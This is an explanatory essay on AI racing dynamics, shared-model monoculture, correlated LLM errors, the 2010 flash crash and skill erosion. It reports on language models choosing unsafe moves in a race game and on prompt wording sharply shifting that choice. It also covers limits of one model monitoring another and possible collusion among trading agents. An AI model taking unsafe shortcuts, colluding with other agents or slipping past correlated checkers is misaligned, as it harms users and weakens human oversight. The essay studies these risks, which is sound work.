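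An exploratory analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the simpler regressions, a player's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high when their rival had just done so. In a different model that allowed for shared tendencies within each pair, the association was much smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the resemblance between rivals may therefore come from what they had in common rather than from one reacting to the other.

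Players who had fallen behind were also more likely to play unsafe, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies. The pattern applies to rounds after both players had chosen safe, and it is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). In a simpler regression, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. An unsafe move by a rival also changes the players' positions, so it is hard to tell imitation from fear of losing.

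In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while a catastrophe in the race models hurts everyone. Players had a selfish reason to be careful, which grew with their own unsafe choices, but many still took the risk. An experiment with a shared disaster would test the theory more directly.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, their behaviour varied much more than the human average would suggest:

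| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Most of the models also varied less in their behaviour than people did. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, while people differed widely at each level of risk. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people but did not respond to its rival's moves as they did. A company that used simulated players to predict how executives would behave in a race could therefore get their average behaviour right but misjudge how they would respond to rivals.

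Instructions that described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points among the models the researchers tested this way. If developers let agents decide how fast to proceed, a sentence in the instructions could affect that decision more than the danger itself does.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on a smaller model outside the group of seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the game only 22% of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with code letters and changed the story around the game, choices sometimes changed though the rules stayed the same. The choices are therefore poor evidence of how a model would weigh a real danger.

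### Whether racing serves the racers

Fudenberg and Koh name Marc Andreessen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tyler Cowen among the writers who argue that a developer who slows down will just be overtaken. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies the argument to countries. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. *Against racing to AGI* quotes him as saying that China is still in contention and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake."

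Aschenbrenner also considers a safety treaty unrealistic, in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He argues that governments that understood the technology well enough to fear it would also understand what they could gain by winning. A country could break out of an agreement quickly, and a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. If he is right, unilateral restraint would give a rival the advantage without preventing the danger.

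*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim that each side should build superintelligence whatever the other does. If neither side builds it, both get 0. If one builds it, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that costs both sides D; otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses L. If both build it, each has an even chance of being first. When a rival pauses, pausing is better than building if

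pD > (1 − p)W, which means p > W/(W + D).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, pausing is the better choice when the other side pauses, as long as p is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The post therefore rejects the view of Hunter Ash, another defender of the arms-race argument, that an agreement makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. In this model, that would be true only if catastrophe were no worse than winning was good.

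The size of L does not appear in the condition, so the fear of losing cannot turn this coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. It does affect how much trust a pause requires. Let winning be worth 1, losing cost 1 and catastrophe cost 9, with a 15% chance of catastrophe:

| One side's payoff | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0 | −2.2 |
| It builds | −0.5 | −1.35 |

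A side should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 63% likely to pause. If the harm from losing were 3 instead of 1, that threshold would rise to 77%. A government could therefore agree that mutual restraint is best and is an equilibrium, and still build because it doubts that its rival will pause. Aschenbrenner's point about breaking out of a treaty is a reason for that doubt. A treaty would need to let each side check on the other quickly enough to respond.

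The disagreement also depends on whose losses count. One commenter on the post noted that getting superintelligence soon might determine whether a particular leader dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. Such a leader might value winning nearly as much as avoiding catastrophe, in which case a pause would be justified only if catastrophe were very likely. The same commenter thought a rival's victory might not be so bad, since many of the loser's values would probably survive. *Against racing to AGI* argues that cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would provide most of the benefits of racing at much less risk, so racing is in no one's interest. That conclusion is stronger than the models support, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do better by racing when the hazard is low.

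A company may instead defend racing by saying it is more careful than its rivals. Suppose a rival working alone would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful company would have a 10% chance. If the careful company joins and each is equally likely to arrive first, the overall risk falls to 20%. But if the competition makes the rival cut its safety work until its own risk is above 50%, the overall risk rises above the original 30%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that private entry generally makes a race more dangerous, while a cautious public project can make it safer and encourage private firms to be more careful. The company's defense therefore depends on whether it will stay cautious when it is losing, and on whether its rivals believe that it will.

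## Many users relying on the same few systems

Developers in a race try to get ahead of one another, but the firms that use their products often just want the system that makes the fewest mistakes. If one system is the most reliable for everybody, they all have reason to choose it. Each firm then has fewer failures, but those failures happen at the same time as everyone else's.

Suppose 100 payroll firms each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. On average one firm a month fails, because 100 × 1% = 1, whether the firms use separate systems or share one that takes all its users down with it. The chance that ten or more fail in the same month is very different. If failures are independent, it is the sum, for k from 10 to 100, of

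(number of ways to choose k firms out of 100) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k),

which comes to about 1 in 13 million. If all the firms share one system, it is 1 in 100.

| Systems in use | Average number of failures | Chance that any firm fails | Chance that ten or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, one per firm | 1 | 63% | 1 in 13 million |
| 5, each with 20 firms | 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1, shared by all | 1 | 1% | 1% |

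Sharing one system has an advantage, since in 99 months out of 100 nothing goes wrong at any firm. Whether that outweighs the risk depends on how harm grows with the number of firms that miss payday at once. Rivals can take over the work of one firm, but if all 100 miss payday, none has capacity to spare. Suppose harm rises with the square of the number of firms affected, from 1 for a single firm to 10,000 for all 100. The average monthly harm is then about 2 with separate systems, 21 with five shared systems and 100 with one.

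No firm has much reason to consider how its choice of system adds to the risk of many firms failing together. If 100 firms use separate systems that each fail independently 2% of the time, and a shared system fails 1% of the time, each firm halves its own risk by switching to the shared one. Once all have switched, the average number of failures falls from 2 to 1, but the chance that ten or more firms fail together rises from about 1 in 29,000 to 1 in 100. The extra harm from a joint failure is an externality, because most of it falls on other firms and their customers.

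### When a better algorithm leads to worse hires

A shared system can also do harm without breaking down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. (Algorithmic monoculture means many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.) Each firm can use its own private ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one from a vendor, who gives every customer the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

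Suppose candidates A and B are equally good and C is weak, but the vendor ranks them A, C, B. If both firms use the vendor's ranking, the first hires A and the second hires C. If the second firm had made its own ranking of B, A, C, it would have hired B. Private rankings contain mistakes too, but they give another chance to good candidates the vendor underrated.

Some invented error rates show how this can turn into a trap:

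| | C comes first | C comes second | C comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ranking | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Shared ranking | 0% | 48% | 52% |

A firm hiring alone would obviously prefer the shared ranking, which never puts C first. With two firms, and with A and B in random order on every list, firm 1's chance of hiring C is:

| | Rival uses private ranking | Rival uses shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
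| Firm 1 uses private ranking | 22% | 25% |
| Firm 1 uses shared ranking | 10% | 24% |

If both use the shared ranking, one of them hires C whenever C comes second, so each has a 24% chance of hiring C. If both use private rankings, the first to hire picks C 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the second has a 30% chance of ranking C above the remaining good candidate. One of them therefore hires C 44% of the time, which gives each a 22% chance.

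Buying the shared ranking is the dominant strategy for each firm, yet both hire C more often than if neither had bought it, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A better algorithm would remove the dilemma. If it put C second only 40% of the time, each firm's chance of hiring C would be 20%, and both would gain from sharing it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second candidate on that list. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate. Then, however accurate the firms' private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though they would do better in total if both kept their private rankings.

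The losses in their examples are small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, the total value of the hires falls by about 4% in one case. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. In one standard model of ranking, sharing a list makes no difference. With some patterns of error and many candidates, a firm does better by using the same list as its rival.

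Later work sets limits on the damage. Hedden and Raghavan report in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and usually the gap is much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight bound for a hiring market of this kind and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly when firms act strategically on the shared ranking instead of just following it. These limits do not cover every case. When a bad hire costs more than they produce, Kleinberg and Raghavan show that sharing can turn the total value from positive to negative, so a ratio no longer means much.

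### Different models, same mistakes

Buying from different developers helps firms avoid a monoculture only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been picking wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

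More recent measurements show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting could not identify which model was right.

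*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of June 2026, on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often each pair of models failed together predicted only 2.3%, so testing models in pairs may underestimate how often they all fail at once. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

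*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out that models could give the same wrong answer because the question is flawed, rather than because they share a weakness. In its small sample of hard science questions, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, so discarding low-confidence answers would have removed few of those errors.

Shared judgments affect people as well as accuracy. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Part of the difference presumably reflects agreement about who was unsuitable. Hedden and Raghavan add that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether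 or not firms share an algorithm. But that total probably matters little to someone whom every firm rejected because of one algorithm's mistake.

### One model checking another

A payroll firm that has stopped reading its agent's changes may let a second model read them instead. How much protection this gives depends on how often both models miss the same fault. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express it in a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent. The share of false claims that both accept is

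p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If a model and its checker each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues used models' internal activity to judge claims and found a correlation of about 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Switching to a checker from another family would reduce the share from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both models' error rates while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would reduce it to 2.0%.

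In tests on 15 models, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). A checker's accuracy therefore matters more to a buyer than who made it. Diversity still has some value, since Chen found that, among models of equal quality, a mixed group does better than repeated answers from one model.

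In these tests, both models judged the same fixed claims. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had given the same answers.

Adding more checkers brings little further protection. For Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes k judges worth

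k / (1 + 0.39(k − 1))

independent votes. Nine judges are worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 91% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some items were open to dispute, but difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some of the errors two models share without knowing the right answers. For example, a tester asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. The method gives a minimum number of shared errors, but it misses every case in which both models' answers are consistent but wrong.

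### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems can also fail together because they react to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the regulators' report at length in *The Flash Crash*, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds details of the worst minutes. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous, and there were fewer buyers than usual.

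1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. Other traders bought futures and sold shares to profit from the price difference, which passed the pressure on to the stock market.
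3. Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-frequency traders joined the selling, and the futures fell by about 3%.
4. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, quickly buying and reselling among themselves, but increased their holdings by only about 200. Nine per cent of 27,000 is about 2,400, so a program that followed volume had reason to sell more although few real buyers had arrived.
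5. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When it resumed, prices steadied and began to recover.
6. Buyers had meanwhile disappeared from the market for many individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.
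7. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

The sixth step most clearly shows how sensible choices added up. The SEC's Gregg Berman explained in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), that trading firms had pulled back because prices had hit their risk limits or they suspected faulty data. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers. Procter & Gamble's shares fell by 23%, nobody provided the $25 million needed to hold them there, and a minute later they were down 36%.

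High-frequency traders do not seem to have started the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' pattern of trading in the E-mini did not change when prices fell. But they and similar traders could absorb little of the selling. Their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, and the fund was selling 75,000.

### Trading halts

Berman compared the firms' separate pauses to a stadium in which half the crowd stands and half sits. Everyone can see if they all do the same thing, so the remedy was a rule that bound every competitor at once. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The rule first covered S&P 500 shares and later nearly all listed shares.

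These pauses began only after a trade at an extreme price, so a mistaken trade could set one off. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, described in its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. The replacement prevents trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes, usually 5%, 10% or 20% either way. If the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The SEC also tightened the rules for the whole market. A fall in the S&P 500 of 7% or 13% in a day stops all trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the afternoon. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

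Stock markets are unusually well suited to such rules because trades pass through a few exchanges that can stop them, and trouble shows up in prices within seconds. If a fault made thousands of companies' agents write the same insecure code, no market price would show the problem and no exchange could halt it.

### Markets and societies of AI agents

The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. AI agents can read news, negotiate and change their plans, and many of them may run on the same model. Suppose each of 100 funds sells once the market has fallen by a set limit, and each sale lowers prices by another 0.05 percentage points. If the funds' limits are spread evenly from 0% to 20%, an initial fall of 5% grows to 6.7%, and a fall of 10% grows to 13.3%. If all the funds use the same model, with a limit of 10%, a fall of 5% triggers no sales, but a fall of 10% makes every fund sell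 and grows to 15%. As with the payroll firms, sharing a system makes small disturbances rarer and large ones worse.

The Bank of England has warned that increasingly autonomous agents could amplify volatility and shortages of buyers and sellers (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). In November, its Financial Policy Committee looked at agents that respond to similar information or interact across institutions. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, thinks new regulation may be necessary (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). The Bank is also considering kill switches for trading agents (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). The events of 2010 suggest that the switches would need to be coordinated, because agents that stop at different moments could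 leave a market without buyers, as the trading firms did then.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries, lists dependence on outside providers and correlated market behaviour among the main vulnerabilities that AI creates. Its 2025 report *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* includes a case study on tracking how far institutions rely on the same providers. These are warnings about what could happen, and none of them reports a crash caused by AI agents.

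Outside finance, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the dangers into miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict between agents with different goals; and collusion. Cooperation between agents, as in collusion, can be bad for everyone else. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's committee, raised collusion as a risk with trading agents.

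Making each agent well behaved may not be enough to prevent outcomes nobody chose. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Ben Bariach and Harry Law imagine the captains of 100 fishing boats hearing a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a full catch, so fewer captains may turn back next time. They expect careful AI agents to face the same disadvantage against less careful ones, without the reputations and laws that restrain people. This is an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how much owners remain answerable for what their agents do.

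### Are shared systems easier to repair?

Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. If every firm uses the same hiring algorithm, discrimination and other faults may be easier to find and remove, because hiring outcomes follow directly from a single ranking. When firms use different algorithms, outcomes depend on how the rankings interact and on who hires first.

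Repairing one shared system can also be much cheaper than repairing many separate ones. Suppose a $1 million inspection cuts a system's monthly chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%. If 100 firms share the system, they can pay $10,000 each, while inspecting 100 separate systems would cost $100 million. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the inspected shared system is ten times as safe as uninspected separate ones. If harm rises with the square of that number, the shared system still causes five times as much harm on average, and becomes safer only when its monthly chance of failure drops below 0.02%. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much worse a joint failure is than the same number of isolated ones.

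A vendor could also combine many rankings into one shared ranking. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan found that this produced the best hires. Separate rankings did almost as well, and an ordinary shared ranking did worse than either. But the separate rankings had independent errors. Language models' errors are correlated, which is why the 15 models in the Colombian test did worse as a group than the best of them did alone.

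Hedden and Raghavan are more concerned that a shared platform that underrates someone early on may stop showing that person to recruiters, and so never get the information that would correct the mistake. Recruiters who search separately might come across the same person at a career fair. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the loss in accuracy from shared rankings, since a firm can gain by finding good candidates the shared algorithm misses.

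That incentive is strong in hiring, where a firm keeps the people it finds. A payroll firm with a separate but slightly less reliable system benefits much less from being different. It may win customers after its rivals all fail together, but it has to deal with its own extra failures every month, and much of the benefit of making the shared failure smaller goes to its rivals and their customers.

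## Loss of skill and the difficulty of going back

When a system shared by 100 payroll firms fails just before payday, a firm can still pay people on time if somebody there knows how to run a payroll without it. The longer the firms have relied on the system, the fewer such people they are likely to have. Loss of skill also encourages further delegation, because an employee who has half forgotten a task gains more from handing it to AI, and then practises it even less.

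In Arthur's model of lock-in, a technology is hard to leave because it improves as other people adopt it. A person's own past use of the technology also makes it harder to leave if they have lost the skill to work without it.

### When experts adopt AI

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a large group of people who all do the same kind of work. Each has a skill, s, between 0 and 1. Someone who works independently earns s, while someone who uses AI earns b, whatever their skill. A better or cheaper AI raises b. Skill changes at a rate of

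- λ(1 − s) for people who work independently;
- −λs for people who rely on AI.

If λ is 0.2 a week, a complete beginner who practises reaches a skill of 0.18 after one week, 0.63 after five and 0.86 after ten. An expert who relies on AI loses skill at the same rate.

About once a week, each person looks at somebody else at random. If that person works differently, the observer copies them with probability

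1/2 + 0.4 × (the other person's earnings − the observer's own).

People therefore tend to copy those who earn more, but they sometimes do the opposite.

In a group of experts, those who work without AI earn 1 and the first to use AI earns b. AI use spreads if b is above 1 and dies out if b is below 1, because the AI user is then more likely to give up AI than another expert is to adopt it. This threshold doesn't depend on how quickly skills fade, since nobody in the group has lost any skill yet.

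### Why a reliant group stays reliant

Now suppose that everyone has used AI for so long that their skill is 0, and that b falls to 0.6. All of them would earn more as experts. If skills did not fade, the first person to stop using AI would immediately earn 1, and the rest would follow. Because skills do fade, this lone holdout has to start again from nothing:

1. On average, one AI user a week looks at the holdout and considers joining, and the holdout considers going back once a week.
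2. The chance that the AI user joins is 1/2 + 0.4(s − b), and the chance that the holdout goes back is 1/2 + 0.4(b − s). Joining is the more likely of the two only when s is greater than b.
3. The holdout's skill starts at 0, so at first going back is more likely. Anyone who joins also starts at 0, because copying a skilled person's choice does not bring that person's skill.
4. Independent work therefore spreads only if a holdout's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is greater than b.

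If holdouts returned to using AI at a constant rate of one half per week, they would last two weeks on average, and their average skill over that time would be λ/(λ + 1/2). Lambiotte writes this as ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ compares the speed of learning with how often people change their minds, and here equals 2λ. With λ at 0.2, this gives an approximate threshold of 0.29. The exact threshold is slightly higher, at 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts return to AI soonest. In simulations with 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users, independent work stopped spreading when b was between 0.30 and 0.34, which is consistent with the exact threshold. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49.

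| Value of AI-assisted work (b) | What a group of experts does | What a reliant group does |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Adopts AI | Keeps using AI |
| Between 0.32 and 1 | Stays independent | Keeps using AI |
| Below 0.32 | Stays independent | Returns to independent work |

When b is between 0.32 and 1, the group's behaviour depends on its history, which is called hysteresis. If b rises from 0.6 to just over 1, experts adopt AI, and they keep using it even if b falls back to 0.6.

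How fast skills fade does not affect the threshold of return. A group that has relied on AI for long enough has no skill left, whether the loss took a month or a decade, and a holdout only has to relearn. But the speed of fading does affect how easily a mixed group tips into full reliance. When b is 0.6 and skills have had time to adjust, the group tips once more than 71% of its members use AI if skill fades at 0.1 a week, but once more than 48% do if it fades at 0.4 a week.

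The outcome also depends on who has the skill. Suppose 70% of a group use AI, b is 0.6 and average skill is 0.6. Lambiotte's simulations imply that the group returns to independent work if all the non-users and 43% of the AI users are experts, but that everyone ends up using AI if 40% of the non-users and 69% of the AI users are. Others can judge a non-user's skill from what that person earns, but they can't see an AI user's skill, which is also fading.

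### A few months of cheap AI

Lambiotte also simulated a temporary price cut by raising b from 0.6 to 1.2 and then returning it to 0.6. People now chose at random in 2% of their decisions, so there were always a few AI users to copy. After 15 weeks of cheap AI, the group went back to independent work in all 20 runs. After 16 weeks, it stayed with AI in 30% of runs, and after 17 weeks in all of them. When skill faded at a quarter of the original speed, the price cut had to last about 37 weeks before the group stayed with AI.

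A company that sells AI below cost for long enough could therefore keep its customers after raising the price, provided b stays above the threshold of return. Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so the number of weeks is only illustrative. A skill that takes years to learn would presumably also fade more slowly, which would give people longer to notice the loss but make returning harder.

### Whether planning ahead would help

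At b = 0.6, one person can go back alone. With λ at 0.2 a week, someone who persisted would earn less than an AI user for about the first five weeks and would make up the loss by about week 11. People in this version of the model are stuck because they copy others based on current earnings, not because their interests conflict, so it is not a prisoner's dilemma.

The picture changes for skills that take years to learn. If a worker discounts future income at a rate r, going back for good is worth λ/(r(λ + r)) and staying with AI is worth b/r. Going back is the better choice if

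λ/(λ + r) > b.

When r is 10% a year and b is 0.6, relearning is worthwhile only if λ is above 15% a year, which means a beginner reaches half of full skill in less than about 4.6 years. If learning takes longer, staying with AI is rational, even for someone who wishes they had never lost the skill. An employer may be even less patient, because an employee who relearns a skill can take it to a rival.

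Workers' interests conflict when AI-assisted work loses value as more people do it, for example because everyone's reports start to sound alike. Lambiotte models this by giving AI users a payoff of b − cx, where x is the share of people who use AI. Suppose b is 1.1 and c is 0.3. The first adopter gets 1.1, so AI spreads. If skills did not fade, adoption would stop at one third, where AI-assisted and independent work both have a payoff of 1. If skills do fade, the average skill of the remaining independent workers falls as more of them are former AI users, and adoption continues until everyone uses AI and gets 0.8. Each adopter lowers the others' payoffs, and holdouts cannot reverse the process because 0.8 is well above 0.32.

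The trap is weaker when AI works better for skilled users. In a version of the model with some crowding and random choices, the range of b in which both outcomes can last is 0.24 wide if skill makes no difference to AI-assisted work, but 0.05 wide if an expert using AI earns 0.4 more than a beginner using the same AI. The case where skill matters may be closer to the truth in programming, where expert users of Claude Code succeeded more often than novices.

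### If beginners hardly learn

Lambiotte assumes that practice helps people most when they know least. Two other models assume that people with almost no skill learn very slowly. In Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, learning requires existing capability, plus a small allowance of 0.01 for what people can pick up without any. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, make no such allowance. The table compares how fast people learn when they do all the work themselves, with the speed at a skill of 0.5 set to 1:

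| Model | Learning speed is proportional to | Speed at skill 0 | Speed at skill 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambiotte | 1 − s | 2 | 1.98 |
| Park and colleagues | (s + 0.01)(1 − s) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Huang and Vishnoi | s(1 − s)² | 0 | 0.08 |

All three models have two lasting outcomes, one with high skill and one with heavy reliance, even though they differ in how beginners learn. That difference does affect when a reliant group can go back. In the second and third models, a group with no skill keeps using AI even if the AI becomes much worse, because a poor AI still does better than its members can and a little practice teaches them almost nothing. In Lambiotte's model, the reliant group can go back when b falls below 0.32, but only because its beginners improve quickly.

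Park and colleagues go further and say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their sensitivity test gives weaker support for this. Raising the allowance for what people can learn from scratch 25-fold, from 0.01 to 0.25, shortens recovery less than threefold, from 78 units of time to 28. Whether recovery takes years or centuries depends mostly on how quickly people learn in general, which Park and colleagues estimated from national maths scores.

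They suggest the higher allowance for individuals and the lower one for institutions. One person who has forgotten a skill can learn it again from colleagues, but if nobody has kept it up, there may be no teachers or manuals. Every expert who stops practising therefore makes relearning slightly harder for everyone else, and has no reason to take that into account.

The "enrichment paradox" is that better AI can leave people and AI together less able to cope when the AI fails. In simulations by Park and colleagues, average human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI is less than 80% as capable as an expert. It drops to 0.59 when AI reaches 85%, and to 0.16 at 90%. On the benchmarks they chose, GPT-4 was already at 86% in March 2023. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis that follows from their equations, since their evidence is about how fast skills fade and doesn't test whether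 they collapse suddenly.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people delegate more when AI gets better results than they do, and less when it gets worse ones. Suppose the AI and the worker both start with a skill of 0.5. With the default rate of skill loss, a worker who starts by delegating less than a third of tasks eventually becomes an independent expert, while one who starts with more than a third ends up with no skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead, the same worker becomes dependent after starting with any share above 11%, and possibly with less. Huang and Vishnoi prove that better AI always enlarges the range of starting points that lead to dependence. It also lengthens the period in which delegation seems to be working.

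If the same worker always delegates a fixed share of tasks, p, there is only one lasting level of skill:

(1 − p)/(1 − p + 2p).

At a fixed share of one fifth, this is 67% of full skill, wherever the worker started. So the trap in this model comes from adjusting delegation to recent results, and a fixed rule for how much to delegate would remove it.

### Evidence from experts

The most discussed evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had started using AI to detect adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They looked only at the 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). The confidence interval for the fall runs from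 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Fortune (2025) reported that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected over-reliance on AI.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas patients have, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

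A trial in Norway provides evidence against lasting harm. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of AI use. The table gives the share of procedures in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
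|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that interval, although the two studies counted different growths. The Norwegian trial had no comparison group, and some doctors were still gaining experience, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

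Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A doctor used to seeing software mark growths on the screen may look less carefully without it, and could drop that habit much faster than relearn a lost skill. But the Norwegian trial did not test doctors without AI during the middle phase, so it cannot show that they lost skill and then recovered. Neither study measured how quickly people relearn, which determines whether a group can go back in Lambiotte's model.

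*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that less experienced Italian software developers produced more and better work during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023. A serious loss of skill would have had the opposite effect. However, ChatGPT was less than six months old, the ban was short, and some developers may have got around it.

### Evidence from learners

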